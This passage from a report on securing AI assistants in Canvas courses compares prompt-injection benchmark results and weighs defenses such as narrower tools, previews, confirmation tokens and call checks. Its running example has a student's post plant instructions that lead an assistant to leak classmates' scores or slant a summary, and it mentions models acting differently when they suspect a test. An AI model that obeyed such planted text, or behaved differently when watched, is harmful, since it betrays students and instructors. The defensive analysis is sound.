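Maiorano's system missed 171 attacks, almost half the total. The model provider's own filter stopped 71 of these, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. An automatic check found no leaked solutions, though it may have overlooked subtle hints. A tutor with weaker instructions might have given more away.

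None of these figures measures the risk from text in tool results. Maiorano excluded instructions that reach a tutor through retrieved documents, uploaded files or LMS integrations, reasoning that tutors mostly handle students' own questions. The attacker in this study is therefore the person typing. A detector for an LMS assistant has to find a few malicious lines in a classmate's otherwise useful post.

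### Tests with course data

A limited search of research papers found no test of injection defenses on LMS tools or course data, though one may exist. The experiments on steered grades used real student answers, but they tested graders, not assistants that fetch work from an LMS. Howard's quiz experiment produced only four answer sheets.

Broad benchmarks have this gap too. *AgentCanary* (2026) has 181 tasks with planted instructions in email, files, chat, calendars, payment systems and social media, but lists no LMS. Email and chat are reasonable stand-ins for a course inbox, but nothing on the list resembles a set of assignment pages, where most of the text is instructions.

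Researchers in other technical fields have begun to build their own tests. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests whether agents that manage computer networks avoid taking an action when the only authorization for it comes from untrusted text. A version for schools could test whether an assistant avoids extending a deadline when the only authorization is a student's post claiming that the instructor approved it.

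### The models' own resistance

AI companies publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Some system cards report how often prompt injection succeeds against the model alone and against the model with added safeguards, and the two rates can differ greatly. These safeguards can include software that scans what the model reads.

Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that tried many known techniques and adapted to the results. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The original safeguards barely helped against this attacker, so a product's claim to have safeguards is, by itself, weak evidence that it resists attacks.

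According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted every attack in a coding test, even after 200 attempts and without safeguards. It was more vulnerable when it operated a computer through the screen, where a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Later models have done much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. The security company Gray Swan ran a broader test covering coding, tool use and work on a screen. Attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. With one attempt, they succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, according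 to TechFeed.

In OpenAI's tests, indirect injection was harder to resist than direct injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October 2026 GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. About 2.9% of the indirect attacks therefore succeeded, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol in August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. This is a modest improvement if OpenAI used the same test both times. Neither source gives separate results with and without added safeguards.

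Most of these numbers come from the companies that sell the models, as reported in the press. Gray Swan's public tracker, launched in December 2026, is more independent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models were close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

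A school that runs an open model on its own computers to keep student data private could therefore have an assistant that is far easier to steer with injected instructions. An inspection layer helps much more there than with Gemini 4 Argon, which resists most attacks on its own.

A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. Anthropic found that its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Both cautions seem to apply to injection,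 though neither is specifically about it.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A defense that stops every attack in a fixed set may still fail against attackers who adapt to how it responds. *NetInjectBench* cites research in which such attackers got past several existing defenses. Nguyen and colleagues cite a large public competition in which participants carried out more than 8,000 successful attacks, including at least one against each of the 13 models.

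The main reason is that in most tests the attacks exist before the defense, so its developers can keep adjusting it until it stops them. LivePI's seven rules are an example. In real use, the defense comes first, and the attacker can keep trying until something works. Developers can also overfit unintentionally by training a detector on examples that share the test's wording.

Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had reached the top of the common robustness tests by July 2026, so OpenAI trained another model to find new attacks. According to TechFeed, Gray Swan's newer test replaced one that Claude models had nearly mastered.

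Students are probably weaker attackers than the participants in a public competition. Most students can't see the instructor's conversation with the assistant, so they may not learn why an attempt failed. But they can see a grade, a reminder or an edited page, and they can try again every week of the course. A realistic test would allow repeated attempts and show the attacker only what a student could see.

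Chu found no benchmark in the surveyed literature, which runs to April 2026, that tests attacks building up over several sessions. The surveyed benchmarks would not cover, for example, an instruction that an assistant copied onto a course page in September and obeyed in November.

### What can be compared

The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 was 0% in a coding test, 10.7% in LivePI, and 78.6% after 200 attempts in a test where the model operated a computer through its screen. All three figures can be correct because the tests gave attackers different opportunities and counted different things.

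| Test | What counts as a success for the attacker | Attempts behind each figure | How it measures the cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFUSE | The planted text changes what the agent does or decides | One run of each attack on a task | Tasks completed under attack |
| LivePI | The agent achieves the attacker's goal | One run of each case | Tool calls interrupted |
| Maiorano's tutor study | The question gets past the screening | One question | Harmless questions blocked |
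| Gray Swan's tests | An attack compromises the model | Up to 15 | No cost figure alongside these rates |

Comparisons within one test are fairly reliable. INFUSE supports the conclusion that instruction reminders worked better than paraphrasing for the models it tested, and LivePI shows that the same agent can resist injections in web tutorials but not in a group chat. Gray Swan's tracker can rank models because each model faces the same number of attacks.

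Results from different tests mostly can't be compared. The 14.3% for instruction reminders in INFUSE and the 0% for LivePI's two layers don't show that LivePI's defense is better, because Nguyen and colleagues tested the reminders against attacks on tasks they had chosen for their vulnerability, while Zhao and colleagues had fitted their rules to the attacks. Maiorano's 46.3% can't be compared with either number, since an attack in that study could get past the screening and still achieve nothing.

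False alarm rates need the same care, because they may be measured per question, tool result, call or whole task. LivePI's defense interrupted 1% of calls, but an instructor would notice interruptions in about 7% of tasks if each one fell in a different task.

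## Controls that do not depend on detection

Even if a detector misses a planted instruction and the model follows it, the assistant can carry it out only if it has the necessary tools. In the discussion example, it needed one tool to fetch the class's scores (call 4) and another to send them to Student A (call 6). A school can remove either tool, limit the permissions of the account they use, or check each call before it runs. None of this requires software to recognize Student A's post as an attack.

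| Control | What it stops in the example | What it costs the instructor |
|---|---|---|
| Offer no tool for reading submissions | Call 4, which leaves call 6 with no scores to send | Changing the tools before any task that involves submissions |
| Use an account that can't see grades | Call 4, because Canvas refuses the request | A second account to maintain, and no help with grading |
| Make the server read-only | Call 6, but also the reminders in call 5 | Sending the reminders by hand |
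| Check the recipients | Call 6, because Student A isn't due a reminder | Writing the rule and handling exceptions |
| Block outside web addresses | Nothing, because the scores travel through Canvas | Some harmless links and images stop working |
| Preview each message | Call 6, if the instructor reads the preview | A confirmation for every message |

Blocking outside addresses would still stop an attack that sends the scores out in the URL of an image or link. The block has to cover the client and every other server connected to it, because a rule in the Canvas server has no effect on a separate email tool.

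### Fewer tools and narrower accounts

canvas-mcp can offer up to 128 tools, but the summary and the reminders need only four. The server has been able to filter its tools by role since version 1.2.0. That helps keep instructors' tools away from a student's assistant, but an instructor's set would presumably still include both submissions and messages.

Splitting the work into two conversations would be safer. In one, the model reads the posts and has no messaging tool. In the other, the model sends the reminders and receives only the ID numbers of students who haven't posted, so it never reads a post. Ordinary software can find those ID numbers by removing the posts' authors from the class list. The instructor has to make two requests instead of one, and somebody has to write the small program that compares the lists.

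Removing one tool may not be enough if another can do the same job. When a student's assistant can't create an announcement, it may try to publish the same text as a discussion post. The posting tool's current description, as listed on Glama, includes an instruction not to do this. A model following a planted instruction might ignore it, so an operator who wants to prevent public posts should remove both tools.

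An access token usually gives as much access as its owner has. Canvas MCP's *Security Policy*, last updated in December 2025, warns that a Canvas token gives full access to its owner's account and that the server can't limit that access. BYU-Idaho's read-only tokens suggest that a school may be able to. The policy recommends considering a separate Canvas account with limited permissions and avoiding administrators' tokens unless necessary. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) similarly recommends that each user have their own login and only limited authority.

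If the assistant has a separate account, Canvas enforces the limit, so a mistake in the MCP server can't remove it. In the discussion example, a school could create a role that allows the assistant to read discussions and send messages but not see grades. The account's history in Canvas would also separate the assistant's actions from the instructor's. But the reminders would arrive under an unfamiliar name, and students might reasonably distrust them.

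Some servers have no write tools. Socket's *canvas-parent-mcp* describes a Canvas server for parents and students that can read what a parent sees in Canvas and, optionally, download files. This is enough for a parent who wants to know what is due on Friday, but would not let an instructor send reminders.

### How canvas-mcp changed

In May 2026, the project's public server offered every tool, including messaging and bulk grading, to anyone with a Canvas token, according to the package description on PyPI. Over the next six months, the developers added labels, previews and a read-only default.

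#### Version 1.9.0: labels and group messages

Version 1.9.0 appeared between May and August 2026, after eleven rounds of adversarial review. Since then, the server has wrapped text from Canvas in provenance labels, which mark it as data and not as instructions. Write tools refuse any text that contains these labels, which presumably stops the assistant from copying a labeled passage, or a forged label, onto a course page.

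Labels require nothing from the instructor, but they work only if the model follows them. Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that the damage an agent can do depends on its capabilities, and that a warning in the prompt does not remove them. A label is a warning of this kind. In the INFUSE tests, about a quarter of attacks still succeeded when delimiters marked each result as data.

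A label is also more useful if it identifies the author. OWASP recommends tracking the provenance of everything an assistant retrieves. If a label gives only Canvas as the source, the instructor's 800-word limit and Student A's request for scores look equally trustworthy. Adding the author's role could help the model tell them apart, although a page that students can edit would need the student role on its label.

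Version 1.9.0 also required a preview before the server sent a message to several people. In the discussion example, this requirement would have applied to the harmless reminder, which went to six students. The message with the scores had only one recipient, so the assistant could have sent it without a preview.

#### Version 1.12.0: confirmation tokens

Version 1.12.0, from August 2026, required confirmation for all seven tools that delete something. Until then, the tool for deleting announcements in bulk had deleted them on the first call. A copy of the project's documentation on TypingMind, a site that lists MCP servers, describes the new procedure:

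1. The assistant calls the tool with its normal arguments. The server deletes nothing and returns a preview with a confirmation token.
2. The assistant shows the user the preview.
3. The assistant calls the tool again with identical arguments and the token.

A confirmation token works once, expires after five minutes, and becomes invalid if the target or arguments change. This prevents an assistant from getting approval to delete one page and then deleting another.

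But the server returns the token to the model along with the preview, so the token doesn't prove that a person has seen the preview. Whether the assistant pauses between the two calls depends on the model and the client. A school that relies on a preview should therefore set the client to require the user's approval for the second call.

*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) compared several clients and found strong guardrails in Claude Desktop, while Cursor was highly susceptible to unauthorized tool calls and hidden parameters. canvas-mcp supports both, so two instructors with the same server and settings could have very different protection. The comparison dates from March, and either client may have changed since.

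#### Version 1.13.0: read-only by default

The developers released version 1.13.0 with a security advisory, GHSA-hmr8-mvr2-mvw5, between August and November 2026. Its main change is that servers users reach over HTTP are now read-only unless the operator lists the write tools they may offer. A school would normally run a shared copy over HTTP.

This is much stronger than a label, because a model can't call a tool that the server doesn't offer. It also avoids a common programming mistake. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Grackle-Ai/Mcp package* (2026) describes another MCP server whose developers wrote the permission check separately into each tool and left it out of several that change data, so a compromised agent could use those tools to alter other agents' work. The software behind that server made no checks of its own, whereas Canvas still checks the user's permissions on every request.

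If an operator allows only `send_conversation`, the assistant can still send the reminders but can't change grades, edit pages or post to forums. It could also still send the message to Student A, because that message uses the same tool as the reminders. Version 1.13.0 addresses this separately by previewing every message, including those with a single recipient.

The release also made smaller changes. The server stops grading with a rubric if it can't verify the rubric's settings, and it requires a preview before replacing an existing syllabus. Remote users can no longer make the server export files to its own disk, where student records might otherwise accumulate on a shared installation.

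The read-only default gives less protection to an instructor who runs canvas-mcp on a laptop. The release notes mention the default only for HTTP servers, and on a laptop the instructor is also the operator. An instructor who enables every write tool during setup to avoid errors later will have little protection left except the previews.

#### Version 1.16.0: the last gap

Version 1.14.0 added inbox messaging to the student tools but kept it off unless the operator enabled it. Version 1.15.0 separated the users of a shared server from one another more strictly. Version 1.16.0, released by November 2026, fixed three privately reported problems and what the developers call the last gap in the earlier prompt-injection advisory.

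The release notes don't identify that gap, so it's unclear which step of an attack the fix stops. Withholding the details for a while is sensible, since many users will still have the old version. A school running version 1.13.0 still has a known weakness even if every setting is correct, and it should upgrade.

Version 1.16.1, which followed in November, tied both the confirmation and the delivery of peer-review messages to the course's numeric ID, among other fixes, so a message can't go to a course other than the one the instructor approved.

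#### What the releases leave open

The tool that adds a post to a discussion publishes it immediately, under the user's name, to everyone who can see the topic. If an operator allows that tool, an assistant following a planted instruction could publish scores without the server showing a preview first. MCP lets a tool carry hints about what it does, and canvas-mcp marks this one as "not destructive". The hint is accurate in that posting doesn't overwrite anything, but a client that asked for approval only before destructive calls would let the post through.

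Grading needs similar care. As described in version 1.8.0, the bulk-grading tool enters grades unless the caller asks for a trial run, which changes nothing. Comments on graded work can't be withdrawn, and each call adds a new one.

The tool that runs programs on the user's computer is the hardest to restrict. The developers show it grading a whole class, so allowing it permits much more than its name suggests. It has been optional since version 1.6.0, and newer versions prevent the programs it runs from writing files or starting other software. The developers still describe its network controls as "best-effort" and recommend stronger isolation for code the user doesn't trust. An instructor who only wants summaries and reminders should leave it off.

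### IgniteAI Agent's limits

Instructure's own assistant, IgniteAI Agent, has fewer settings that a school could misconfigure. In April 2026, Instructure distinguished the limits it had chosen deliberately for the agent from those it expected to remove.

The deliberate limits are that the Agent won't change grades in the Gradebook, act outside the user's permissions or replace the educator's judgment. Educators are supposed to review and approve all content, summaries and changes before students receive them. Instructure also listed several things the Agent couldn't do yet:

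- It couldn't process uploaded files or take in information from outside Canvas.
- It couldn't carry out large operations across many courses.
- It couldn't connect to third-party tools.
- It couldn't continue if the user left the page.

Instructure seems to have lifted at least one of these temporary limits, since the Agent that ListEdTech described after Instructure's 2026 conference could work on many courses at once. The planned connections to outside products would weaken the limits on external content and third-party tools. The deliberate limits are more likely to have lasted, because Instructure presents them as part of the design. But a school should confirm that each limit still applies before relying on a list from April.

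The Agent does not support files, so a student can't use a PDF to pass it a prompt injection in text that a reader doesn't see. Discussion posts and course pages can still reach the Agent. If Instructure adds support for files, a school that tested the Agent in the spring will need to test it again.

The Agent is barred from changing grades, which rules out one serious kind of damage, but a planted instruction could still lead it to move a deadline if the instructor approved the change. Requiring the instructor to stay on the page is inconvenient, but it also prevents the Agent from working overnight with nobody watching.

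Educator review protects students only if Canvas holds the action until the educator approves it. Jarmak distinguishes a review that only records an objection from one that can stop the action. A school can find out which kind it has by asking the Agent to make a small change in a test course, withholding approval, and checking whether the change was made.

### Checking a call before it runs

A recipient check examines the assistant's proposed action instead of the text that led to it. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe open-source software that does this for any tool call. (Chen and colleagues' AEGIS, the detector that uses a model's hidden states, is unrelated.) The software intercepts a call after the model has written it and before the tool runs, in three steps:

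1. It extracts all the text in the call's arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. If there is too much text to extract completely, it treats the call as suspicious.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks, dangerous commands and leaks of private data.
3. It checks the call against the operator's policies, which specify the values each argument may have.

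The software then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. While a call is on hold, the agent can't run other tools or ask the model for anything else. The reviewer sees the name of the tool, its full arguments and the reasons for concern, and has up to five minutes to decide. An instructor who is teaching at the time would probably miss the request.

In tests, the software blocked all 48 attacks and flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, far less than the second or more that an LLM judge typically takes. The delay and false alarm figures are encouraging, but the perfect score against attacks is less informative because Yuan and colleagues chose the attacks from known techniques, which are what the patterns detect. They acknowledge that the system may miss new variants.

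All six false alarms came from ordinary database queries containing "OR", a word that also appears in many database attacks. An assistant that posts exercises for a database course could easily trigger the same false alarms.

#### What it would do with Student A's message

The standard patterns would probably let the scores go to Student A, so the school would need its own policy. A list of classmates and their marks doesn't resemble a database attack or a dangerous command. The private-data patterns match items such as email addresses and card numbers, so they might catch the message only if it also contained one of those.

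The purpose of the task can determine who may receive messages. Before the assistant sends anything, ordinary software can subtract the 24 students who have posted from the class of 30 and allow messages only to the remaining six. Anyone who plants an instruction in this discussion must have posted in it, so the attacker can't be on the list. A policy that allowed messages to any member of the course would fail, since Student A is a member.

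An accomplice who hasn't posted could still receive a reminder, though, and the assistant might include the scores in it. To prevent this, the school could also require a fixed text for all six reminders. The instructor could then no longer have the assistant write personal messages, which matters little for a reminder but would make the rule useless for feedback on an essay.

Rules this specific take work to write, and they suit tasks that an instructor repeats every week. For an unusual request, nobody will have written a rule. A judge that compares the tool call with the user's goal, like the one in OpenAI's Guardrails, can cover more situations, but the text it examines can influence its judgment.

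#### What it adds to inspecting results

A check on the tool call works regardless of how the instruction reached the model. It can catch an instruction that the detector missed or that an attacker spread over several posts. It can also catch the model's own mistakes, such as a reminder to the wrong student. The check is usually easier too, because deciding whether this person should receive this message takes less judgment than deciding whether any of 24 posts contains an attack.

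Inspecting the result has the advantage of acting earlier. By call 6, the scores are already in the conversation and could appear in the assistant's answer or in a later message. A check at call 4 could prevent that, but a school can't easily write a strict rule against reading submissions, because instructors' assistants read them so often.

Yuan and colleagues' software also misses calls that bypass it. It attaches to the code libraries that developers use to run a model, so it is better suited to an assistant that a school has built than to a finished product such as Claude Desktop. Its records are useful whether or not it blocks anything, because a suspicious instructor could find call 6 in them afterwards. Each record includes a hash of the one before, so later tampering is detectable. canvas-mcp can also log access, but only if its operator turns that on.

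### Approval fatigue

Previews and held calls depend on a person's attention, which declines with repetition. If the client asked about every call, the instructor who makes ten requests a week would have to approve 900 calls in a term. Nearly all would be harmless, and after a few weeks the instructor would probably approve calls without reading them. If only one call in each request changes or sends something, asking only about those calls would reduce the total to 150.

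Combining previews with a recipient check could reduce the number of approval requests much further. The six reminders would go out without approval because their recipients match the list, and the instructor would have to review only the message to Student A. The instructor is also more likely to read a request carefully if one appears once a month rather than several times a day. However, a mistake in the rule would go unnoticed for longer.

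A school can decide separately for each kind of action how much the assistant may do without approval. Jarmak suggests extending an agent's authority one step at a time within a single class of action, and not treating success in one class as evidence about another. After a term of accurate reminders, an instructor might reasonably let the assistant send reminders without approval, but that record would not justify letting it enter grades. Jarmak also recommends permanently keeping a minimum level of approval.

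The preview should make a bad tool call obvious. It should show every recipient's name, the complete message and the real address behind each link. Software should build it from the call's arguments, because a model following a planted instruction could leave details out of a description it wrote. The preview is also a tool result, so canvas-mcp's privacy setting for anonymization could replace the names in it with codes. An instructor who saw "Student_" and eight characters might approve a message to Student A without knowing who that was, because few people would look up every recipient.

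### Harm that needs no write tool

None of the controls described so far would stop Student A from getting a flattering mention in the summary, because the assistant can add one without making an unusual tool call. Even an assistant with a read-only server could write the slanted summary, and no one would be asked to approve anything.

The assistant can make its summary easier to check by linking each statement to the posts behind it, which follows Jarmak's advice to put provenance where the review happens. Software can then list every post that the summary doesn't cite. If a planted instruction had made the assistant leave out a complaint about a group project, the post with the complaint would appear on that list. The list wouldn't reveal exaggerated praise, but the links would let the instructor compare the praise with what Student A wrote.

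Reading a few posts at random is unlikely to reveal a single omission. If the summary has left out one of 24 posts, an instructor who reads three has only a 12.5% chance of choosing that one. Random checks work better against an instruction that has distorted the whole summary.

A more thorough remedy is to process each post separately. OWASP recommends having a model return structured, limited answers instead of free text. For each post, the model could record whether the student seems confused, which part of the reading is involved and whether the post contains a complaint. Ordinary software would then count the answers. Student A's instruction could distort the entry for Student A, but it could not hide someone else's complaint, because the model would never process the two posts together. However, the instructor would get a table instead of a readable account of the discussion, and the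 model would lose the context needed to understand replies.

Processing each submission separately doesn't protect grades, because a student who wants a higher score needs to influence only the assessment of their own work. An instructor could grade a random sample before seeing the assistant's scores, then compare the two. This would reveal a problem that affects much of the class but would usually miss a single student's planted instruction, so the instructor still has to read the submission when the grade matters.
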